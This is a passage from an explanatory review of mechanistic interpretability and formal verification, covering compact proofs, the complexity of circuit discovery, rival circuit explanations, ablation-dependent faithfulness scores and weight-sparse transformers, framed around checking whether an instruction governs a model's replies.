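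Compact proofs can avoid that growth. The proof that looks at three numbers at a time takes a number of steps proportional to v³k², for a vocabulary of size v and a sequence of length k. With 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, that is about 10²¹ steps, which a large computing cluster can perform. If a language model were one attention head that picked out the largest token, a proof about it would be feasible. The proof needs so few steps because it relies on knowing how the whole model works and because errors pass through only one layer. Neither condition holds for a production model, and this, rather than the number of inputs, is the real obstacle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that it is an open problem how to scale compact proofs to much larger models and still get informative bounds. They cite forthcoming work by Jaburi and others on fine-tuning networks to match an interpretation of them,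 which would change the network to suit the proof.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what it proves. The template that Gross and colleagues use allows any scoring rule with a formal definition, which again leaves out vague constraints such as "no medical advice". The statement must also specify a distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues give every sequence of numbers equal weight, which is reasonable for their task. But almost all of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts are strings of unrelated tokens that no customer would type, so a model could comply with its instructions on 99.9 per cent of them and still fail on every real question. There is no formal description of the prompts that people send.

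### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest getting around structureless errors by replacing worst-case bounds with "typical-case heuristic guarantees". The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, and goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu (2022). A heuristic estimator treats quantities as independent unless it is given a reason to treat them as related.

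A worst-case bound can be far larger than an estimate that treats errors as independent. Suppose 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, add up to shift a logit. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the shift is 100. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the typical shift is about 1. When the right answer leads by a margin of 5, the worst-case bound can't rule out that the errors change the answer, while under the estimate they rarely will. But the estimate is wrong if the errors tend to have the same sign, which might happen on an unusual prompt or one that an attacker has designed.

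Rare outputs are a natural test for such estimates, because sampling a model's replies gives little information about something that happens once in many millions of runs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tried to estimate how often small transformer language models would choose a particular unlikely token on inputs from a precisely defined distribution. One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token, then adjusts the estimate to account for the search. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare case, without needing to find an example. Both did better than plain sampling, but the methods that search for examples did better than those that extrapolate from the model's internal values.

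## Limits in principle: hard searches and rival explanations

Every proof in the previous section began with an explanation that someone had already found. For a production model, software would have to find the explanation, and a verifier would then need a reason to prefer it over others that fit equally well. Theorists have proved limits on both steps, though the limits depend a good deal on the assumptions in the proofs.

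### Finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, treat circuit discovery as a family of computational problems about MLPs, with single neurons as the components. The basic problem is to find, for a given network, input and number u, at most u neurons that give the network's output when they run alone. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit can be checked by running it, but every known method of finding one takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

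Checking a proposed circuit is also hard if it has to match the network on all inputs instead of one. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this global version of the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class theorists believe is strictly harder than NP. A guarantee would require the global version, but in practice researchers test circuits on a sample of prompts. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on one dataset often fail on another.

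Even among small circuits, the number of candidates grows quickly with size. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, few enough for a researcher to test them all, but about 770 trillion sets of ten. Growth of this kind is probably unavoidable in general, since Adolfi and colleagues show that the search stays intractable even for a small circuit in a shallow network with small weights. They also rule out efficient methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

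Other questions about circuits vary in difficulty:

| Question about a network | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which few neurons are enough alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Which few neurons change the output when ablated? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which few neurons bring about another run's output when patched? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
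| Which neurons respond to one group of inputs and not to another? | Efficient | Open |
| Which neurons are enough, with at least one known to be essential? | Efficient | Open |

The question about losing neurons matters for the bank's assistant because an instruction and a trained habit may each be enough to keep an account number secret. To rule out a backup, a researcher has to try removing every combination of components. Adolfi and colleagues show that the number of runs grows exponentially only with the number of suspected components, so a shortlist of 20 needs at most about a million runs per prompt. Researchers still have to choose the shortlist, and the search won't test for a backup they didn't suspect.

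The last problem in the table, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, takes surprisingly few tests. Suppose a researcher lists a million neurons in any order and removes them from the top. With none removed, the network gives its usual output, and with all of them removed it presumably doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron changes the output. Repeatedly halving the interval finds such a point in 20 runs. The neurons that remain just before the change form the circuit, and the next neuron to be removed is essential to it. Hadad and colleagues analyse an exhaustive search for a circuit in which every neuron is essential, and that search may need a number of tests proportional to the square of the network's size.

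Much practical circuit discovery removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour hardly changes. This method is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but Adolfi and colleagues consider it well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain any number of superfluous neurons. If a search returns a circuit that includes a neuron for "reply in French", that neuron may be superfluous, so its presence is not evidence that the constraint governs the output. A researcher would have to ablate or swap that neuron to find out.

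### Asking whether any prompt breaks a rule

A company could try to prove directly that no prompt makes the model break a rule, without analyzing the circuit. Such a proof would guarantee compliance, even though it would not show that the constraint governs the output.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. The general problem is to decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one text, or at least one text of a certain kind. One of the paper's examples is a format rule that certain keys must always be followed by a value. Verifying that the transformer enforces this rule means showing that it accepts no text that breaks it.

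Sälzer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer in a class that theorists commonly study, whether the transformer accepts any input. The proof uses a puzzle in which tiles must form a triangle of any size, starting and ending with given tiles and following rules about which tiles may sit side by side or one above the other. No algorithm can tell, for every set of tiles, whether a solution exists. Sälzer and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a four-layer transformer that reads a list of tiles and accepts exactly the valid solutions. Its first two layers work out the row and column of each tile, the third compares the tile with its neighbours, and the fourth combines the results. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a transformer accepts anything could therefore also tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

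Two later papers prove undecidability differently, using the theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) does so for a much simpler architecture that has no information about word order. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) concerns C-RASP, a small language for programs that count symbols, which theorists use as a model of what transformers can compute. In the proof, the number of times each letter occurs stands for an unknown in the equation, and the program accepts some text only if the equation has a solution.

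All these theorems allow texts of unlimited length. A deployed model has a maximum prompt length and computes with a fixed number of bits. Either restriction makes the problem decidable, but it remains hard. With a length limit n, finding an accepted text is NP-complete when running time is measured against n itself. With fixed precision and no length limit, Sälzer and colleagues show that the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer, even for a method allowed to guess the right text. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) find that, for fixed-precision transformers, both this problem and deciding whether two transformers agree on every input can require exponential memory. Checking that a circuit is faithful on every input is a case of the second problem when the circuit is itself a transformer.

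### What worst-case results leave open

The tile-checking transformers are hard to analyse by design. A hardness theorem rules out an efficient method that works for *every* network of a kind, but a verifier needs only one for a single trained network. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives an example at the other extreme, a two-layer transformer that accepts exactly the well-formed strings of brackets. Its first layer checks that no closing bracket comes before its partner and compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and its second layer collects the results. A reader can follow that argument and be certain that the transformer handles strings of any length correctly, although no algorithm could produce such an argument for every transformer.

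A prompt that makes a model reveal an account number is short, conclusive evidence of a violation, but there is generally no comparable evidence that no such prompt exists. Most theorists believe that the complexity classes NP and coNP are different. If they are, some transformers obey their rule on every permitted input but have no reasonably short proof that they do. Gross and colleagues showed that some small trained networks do have short proofs, but nobody knows whether large language models have them too.

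Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce networks with a benign structure, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because search methods give inconsistent results across tasks and settings. This evidence is weaker than a theorem, since a bad method can fail on an easy problem. The theorems are also limited in scope. Adolfi and colleagues analyse MLPs, though their results carry over to neuron-level searches in transformers, which contain MLPs. The hardness proofs of Sälzer and colleagues assume attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions, and leave open whether the same holds for ordinary attention, which gives every position some weight. A general-purpose verifier that is always right and always fast is therefore probably impossible, but one that exploits the structure of a particular model may be possible.

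### Two explanations of the same six nodes

Even a perfect search may return more than one answer. Hadad and colleagues' six-node network is small enough to show exactly what this would mean for a constraint. Let x₁ be the language the customer writes in and x₂ the language the instruction requires, with 0 for French and 1 for German. The network outputs x₂, so its reply always follows the instruction.

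There are 64 ways to select nodes from this network, and 16 of them reproduce the output on every input. Five of the 16 contain no unnecessary nodes: {v₁}, {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}. Node v₁ stores the required language, so the first selection suggests a simple explanation, that the network copies the instruction's language into the reply. In the second, v₂ stores the customer's language and v₄ stores whether the instruction disagrees with it, which suggests that the network replies in the customer's language and switches if there is a mismatch. This second explanation has no variable for the required language.

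Swapping activations doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the customer's language is French and the instruction is to answer in German. The experimenter copies v₄ from a run in which both are German, which changes its value from "mismatch" to "no mismatch". The second explanation predicts a reply in French, and the network does reply in French. Its predictions also hold for every other choice of base and source, and for swaps of v₂ or of both nodes. The first explanation always predicts the result of swapping v₁. Both explanations therefore have an interchange intervention accuracy of exactly 100 per cent.

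The definition used here requires only that *some* internal variable carry the constraint, and v₁ qualifies, so the constraint governs the reply. A rival explanation does not refute that claim, but it matters if the company changes the instruction to "answer in Italian". A model that copies the required language can obey, while a model that represents only whether there is a mismatch cannot, because a yes or no doesn't specify which language to use. Tests with two languages could never reveal this difference, however many were run.

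### Rivals in trained networks

Trained networks raise the same problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls it the Rashomon effect and notes that researchers can find several distinct circuits for one behaviour of a language model, depending on how they analyse it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that many algorithms can fit the same network.

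Networks that behave alike can also differ in mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 are always right, but at the paper's threshold for a sufficient circuit, ten need two hidden units, nineteen need three and one needs four. The paper also compares GPT-2 Small with five models of the same design, trained with one recipe from different random starting points, on identifying who receives an object. All six are right on about 99 per cent of prompts, but GPT-2 Small needs three attention heads and the others need two each.

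These comparisons are between networks, so they don't show that a single network has rival circuits. In each of the five newer models, exactly one pair of heads is sufficient. The answer can be unique when "sufficient" has a fixed definition and the circuit is small enough to check every candidate, but that uniqueness depends on the definition and on treating whole heads as the components. A verifier also can't assume that a circuit confirmed in one model will be present in another that behaves the same.

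Even a well-defined claim takes many runs to confirm when a circuit's score is close to the threshold. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the number of runs an audit needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the score and the threshold. A circuit that exceeds the threshold by 0.001 would need about 10,000 times as many runs as one that exceeds it by 0.1.

### A map that can find any variable

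The rival explanations of the six-node network at least refer to nodes that anyone can inspect. In larger networks, researchers transform the activations before looking for the variable in them, as Geiger and colleagues do with rotations. How much they can conclude from the outcome depends on which transformations they allow.

Suppose a model always answers in the language the instruction demands, and consider four prompts that combine a French or German instruction with a French or German customer. A middle layer holds a different vector for each prompt. Without knowing what these vectors encode, an experimenter makes a table that translates each one into a pair, such as "instruction French, customer German". To swap the required language between two runs, the experimenter looks up both pairs, replaces the first entry of one with the first entry of the other, and translates the new pair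 back into a vector. That vector is always one of the original four, so the rest of the model answers correctly, as it does for the corresponding prompt.

Every swap succeeds, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. But this follows merely from the model answering the four prompts correctly and the layer representing each one differently. The "variable" comes from the experimenter's table, and a behavioural test would have provided the same information.

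Sutter and colleagues prove that this can always happen if there is no restriction on the map, apart from its being reversible. Any algorithm for a task then counts as a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, for all swaps between actual runs. The theorem has five premises:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy this, if one ignores rounding.
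- At each layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output. This can fail in theory, but language models in use seem able to produce every token.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The second premise makes a lookup table possible. The third covers swaps that create a combination no prompt produces. For those swaps, the table can point to any activations that lead to the predicted output.

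The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and an experimenter might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible, reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on Pythia, a family of language models, with unfinished sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Among the fully trained models, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters could complete the sentences correctly, yet the maps also fitted the algorithm to models with 31 and 70 million. The maps even reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, which have learned nothing. The likely reason is that the map itself reads the order of the names from the activations and writes back activations that make the rest of the model output the right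 name.

By the same method, a verifier could certify that "answer in French" governs the output of a network with random weights.

### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, which can't act as arbitrary lookup tables. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. Most published work uses linear maps. However, this restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models store some concepts in a non-linear form. If a model stored the required language that way, a linear test would fail even though the constraint did govern the output. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may do part of the task themselves.

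The other reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the flexible map failed. This looks like a good way to detect a lookup table, but the choice of inputs matters, because the flexible maps did well on unseen sentences of the same kind. For a constraint on language, a verifier could train the map on French and German and test it on Italian, then repeat the test with new wordings of the instruction. It would also make sense to fit the same kind of map to a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the copy scores just as well, the result is not evidence about the trained model.

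None of this yields a principled rule for how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers debated the same question about probes years ago and never settled it. They recommend deciding case by case. That is reasonable advice for a scientist but awkward for an auditor, because two auditors could choose different maps and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

### When only one explanation mentions the constraint

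The bank's assistant may withhold an account number because it is following the instruction, or because it was trained to tell unidentified customers nothing about their finances. If every customer in the test is unidentified and the instruction is always present, both explanations predict every reply. The verifier can then certify only that the assistant complied on those prompts.

Having an identified customer ask for the number while the instruction is in force would distinguish the explanations, because only the first predicts a refusal. Replacing the internal value that represents the instruction is a less decisive test when the customer is unidentified. If the model still withholds the number, the habit may be acting as a backup, the experimenter may have replaced the wrong activations, or the instruction may play no part.

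The verifier can run such tests only for rival explanations that someone has thought of. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes, a search that starts from a given algorithm cannot discover a circuit for an algorithm that nobody specified. When the verifier reports that a constraint governs an output, it therefore has to state which maps it allowed, which prompts and swaps it tested, and which rival explanations it ruled out.

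## Testing circuits by intervention on narrow tasks

Researchers who cannot prove that an explanation of a language model is right can still test it by intervening on the model, and most such tests cover one narrow task at a time. In the classic example, the model completes a sentence about two people. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the next word should be "Mary", and GPT-2 Small nearly always gets such sentences right. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which attention heads find that name. The name is the indirect object, so these heads are known as the indirect-object circuit, and researchers have since tried out many new tests on it.

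### Two scores for one circuit

If a circuit produces a behaviour, the behaviour should survive when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and it should disappear when the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest. To put a number on this, the researcher needs a measure of the behaviour, m. For subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", m can be the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over a dataset. Arora and colleagues then score a circuit with two formulas:

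Faithfulness = ( m(circuit alone) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(full model) − m(nothing) )

Completeness = ( m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(full model) − m(nothing) )

Here m(nothing) comes from runs with every component ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

Suppose the right verb's margin over the wrong one is 3.8 in the full model, −0.2 with everything ablated, 3.4 with only the circuit intact, and 0.6 with only the circuit ablated. Subtracting the fully ablated baseline of −0.2 from each of the other values gives a faithfulness of 3.6/4.0 = 0.90 and a completeness of 0.8/4.0 = 0.20. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour, but the rest of the model can still produce a fifth of it.

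The scores don't have to add up to 1. If a model had two separate routes to "are", each sufficient, a circuit containing only one of them could have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness close to 1. Only the completeness score would reveal the missing route. The bank's assistant may also have two sufficient routes, one from its instruction and one from its trained habit.

Neither score tests a hypothesis about what each part of the circuit does. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the behaviour persists. If the hypothesis is that a certain head passes on only which name occurs twice, then replacing its activation on a sentence in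 which John occurs twice with its activation on any other such sentence should not change the behaviour.

A full test takes a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths through all 12 layers. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) say this approach is often intractable and leave it out of their experiments.

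### The score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with other, equally reasonable methods.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole components |
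| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the average | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the recipient second | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Some combinations give scores above 100 or below 0 per cent. The median was well over 100 per cent when the researchers ablated connections and respected token positions, the combination that best fits the original hypothesis. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit's output favours the right name by a wider margin than the whole model's does.

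Two invented prompts show how much the last row of the table can matter. Suppose the full model's margins on them are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2.0/2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent.

Scores also vary widely from prompt to prompt when the method stays the same. The middle half spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of per cent. So the circuit can match the model on average and still fail to match it on many prompts, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to verify a particular reply.

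Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program instead of trained, so its algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers set its activation to zero, which destroys the positions, but not if they swap in the activation from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on such models, but all three recovered the right circuit once Miller and colleagues defined that circuit with the same kind of ablation that the searches used.

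Intervention tests can miss the components that carry a constraint if every prompt shares that constraint. Suppose every prompt in a test set begins with "Answer in French". Replacing a component's activation with its average across the prompts, or with its activation on another prompt, does not remove the information that the reply must be in French. A circuit could therefore get perfect scores while omitting every component that carries this information. To find those components, a test has to use prompts that demand different languages.

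### Published circuits under stricter tests

A score of 87 per cent also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three statistical tests:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round. The test allows anything between 40 and 60 per cent.
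- *Independence.* After the researcher ablates the circuit, the remaining performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- *Minimality.* Removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added as a dummy.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
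| Continuing a repeated sequence (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next argument in Python documentation (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 Small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing "from 1973 to 19…" with a later year (GPT-2 Small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is strict because it counts how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse fails. Passing can still be weak evidence that a circuit is good. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no clear difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

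A milder test compares each circuit with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent the size of the model, so they are not arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also found that ablating either of these two circuits did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, but not when they were set to zero. Both formulas treat m(nothing) as the bottom of the scale, but this result means it may not be, and a completeness score could then be negative. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

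### A different sample, a different circuit

The tests described so far varied the test and kept the circuit fixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) asked how much the circuit changes when a search runs on slightly different data. They drew 100 new datasets from an original dataset by sampling prompts with replacement, so that each new dataset repeated some prompts and lacked others. They tested GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on indirect objects, later years and subject-verb agreement. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

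| What changed | Mean overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Dataset, for the same task | 0.790 | 30% |
| Wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

At an overlap of 0.561, two circuits of 100 connections share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8, or about 89 shared connections. Rewording changed circuits less than resampling did, which is mildly encouraging for constraints, since companies can word the same instruction in many ways. However, the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb task, so the averages cover different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

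The search settings also affect which circuit the search finds. On the task about years, two changes to the settings changed the result in Llama 3.2 Instruct from a circuit of 28 connections to one of 10, with only three in common. The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts, so this score gives no reason to prefer either. On indirect objects, every circuit the researchers found in this model disagreed with it on at least 69 per cent of prompts. The search probably never found a good circuit for that task, so the differences among those circuits are only weak evidence of rival mechanisms.

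Some of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of single connections exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. But exact measurement requires separate runs for every connection, so most searches estimate the effects from gradients. They multiply the difference between two activations by the slope of m, which requires only two ordinary runs and one backward pass to cover all connections. In these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues therefore stress that instability would be expected if a behaviour had several valid circuits, but that noise can also cause it.

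### Components that take over

Ablating a component shows what a model does without it, which is not always a good guide to what the component was doing. Suppose head A adds 3 to the margin in favour of "Mary", and head B adds nothing while A is working but adds 2.5 if A's output is missing. Ablating A lowers the margin by only 0.5, and ablating B changes nothing. A researcher who tests one head at a time will conclude that neither matters much, even though ablating both lowers the margin by 3. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 Small and included them in their circuit.

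Compensation can also happen when no other component takes over for the one removed. Llama models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before later steps use it. Suppose a head and the rest of the network each contribute 3 to the margin before division, and the divisor is 2. The margin is then 3. Removing the head leaves a contribution of 3, but the vector is now smaller, so the divisor may drop to 1.5. The margin would then be 2, although the rest of the network accounted for only 1.5 before.

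Researchers can prevent this by holding the later components at their values from the ordinary run. In the example with two heads, B then stays at zero when A is removed, and the margin falls by the full 3. Arora and colleagues similarly treat attention weights and divisors as constants when they estimate the importance of components. Researchers can instead ablate a whole group of components together, as in the completeness score, which works if the group includes the backup.

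The right remedy depends on the claim. Holding B fixed shows how much the model relied on A in that run, so it suits testing whether a constraint governed a particular reply, but it creates a combination of activations that may never occur naturally. Ablating A and B together shows what it would take to remove the behaviour, which matters more to someone who wants to disable it. Barez and colleagues cite redundant pathways as one reason circuits are rarely strictly necessary and sufficient.

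### Switching on an unused pathway

Patching can also mislead in the opposite way, by producing an effect through a mechanism the model never uses. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). It arises when researchers patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component, as they do with the rotations of Geiger and colleagues.

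Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a and b. Here a is 1 if the instruction is to reply in French and −1 if it is to reply in German, but no later part of the model uses a. Later parts do use b, and a negative b would make a German reply more likely, but b is 0 on every prompt. The layer therefore has no influence on the language of the reply.

Suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction, replacing the sum a + b with its value from another run and leaving the difference a − b unchanged. In the base run, where the reply should be in French, the sum and the difference are both 1. In the source run, where the reply should be in German, the sum is −1. After the patch, the sum is −1 and the difference is still 1, so a is 0 and b is −1. Later layers receive a negative b for the first time, and the reply shifts towards German, as the researcher predicted. An automatic search for the most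 effective direction will tend to pick the diagonal, because patching a or b separately does nothing.

Swapping the whole layer exposes the mistake, because a then becomes −1, b stays at 0, and the reply remains in French. This example may not justify a general rule of distrusting any direction that has an effect when its whole layer has none.

But the rule can reject a correct explanation. Suppose that a and b are both 1 for French and −1 for German, and that, through later parts of the model, increasing a makes French output more likely and increasing b makes it less likely by the same amount. Swapping the whole layer has no effect because the two cancel out, yet a carries the required language and the model uses it. Something like this occurs in practice, since the indirect-object circuit includes heads that make the right answer less likely. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues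 objected in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion covers explanations anyone would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the directions.

It helps to check whether the model ever produces the patched values. The first example sets b to a value that it has on no prompt, while the second sets a to a value that it has on every German prompt. Researchers should make this check before claiming that a direction represents a constraint.

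### 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Because scores depend so heavily on method, researchers can compare search methods only on shared tasks with shared settings. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides these for finding circuits and for finding variables in activations. Its results support the gradient-based estimates but cast doubt on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a short list of active features, for locating variables researchers already know about. Arora and colleagues reported in 2026 that a newer method, RelP, outperforms the other gradient-based methods on the benchmark. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current prompt, then scores all the neurons in one backward pass.

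Arora and colleagues used this method to obtain what may be the cleanest circuit result so far in a language model of useful size. They tested subject-verb agreement in the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence. One kind puts a distracting noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" rather than "do". For each kind, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical number, then scored the selection on 40 other pairs. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues.

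The circuit is less compact than it appears from that number, because the test counts only MLP neurons as components and leaves the attention heads free to move information about the subject to the verb. The circuit also has far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. Forty pairs is also a small sample. If each pair were scored as a pass or a fail, the Hoeffding bound would fix the success rate only to within about 21 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

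A second experiment comes closer to testing whether something *governs* an output. Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-following version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then scaled each group's activations up or down. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. For most of the 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

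These changes match what the neurons supposedly represent, which an ablation alone would not show. But the researchers chose the groups after seeing which neurons were active, and labels chosen that way can fit the examples studied better than new ones. A stronger test would set the labels and predictions before trying them on new questions.

### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model so that its circuits are small to begin with. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually during training, to less than 1 per cent in the sparsest models. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others.

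On simple tasks, the circuits in weight-sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar ability to predict text. The circuits could perform the tasks on their own, and ablating them while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in the ordinary models used for comparison.

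For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits easier to read but the model worse at its tasks. Larger sparse models are both easier to read and more capable, but Barez and colleagues write that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, and that training them takes substantially more computation. Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of times as many weights. For now, a company that wanted small circuits would have to serve its customers a much weaker model.

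*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also proposes using sparse models to study ordinary dense ones. The method trains a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations at each layer. The training requires text prediction to work even when a run switches from one model to the other partway through. Researchers could then look for a constraint in the sparse model and use the bridges to apply their intervention to the dense one. They would still have to show that the dense model computes the answer in the same way, because the bridges can translate activations well enough for prediction even if the two models compute differently between them.

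### Five dimensions of evidence

Barez and colleagues propose judging all such results on five dimensions and argue that doing well on one is not enough. They use "completeness" in its ordinary sense, so a high value is good.

| Dimension | Question | How the circuit studies do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Partly met. Gradient estimates are good enough to find the subject-verb neurons but noisy for single connections in GPT-2 Small. |
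| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components explain, and on how many prompts? | Met on average for subject-verb agreement. The indirect-object circuit fails on many single prompts. |
| Stability | Do the findings survive new samples, settings and wordings? | Mostly not met. Anani and colleagues guarantee it for small changes to the dataset. |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Necessity and sufficiency are met for the subject-verb neurons and the weight-sparse circuits. |
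| Human interpretability | Do the explanations help people predict or correct the model? | Not established. Arora and colleagues concede that their circuits have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. |

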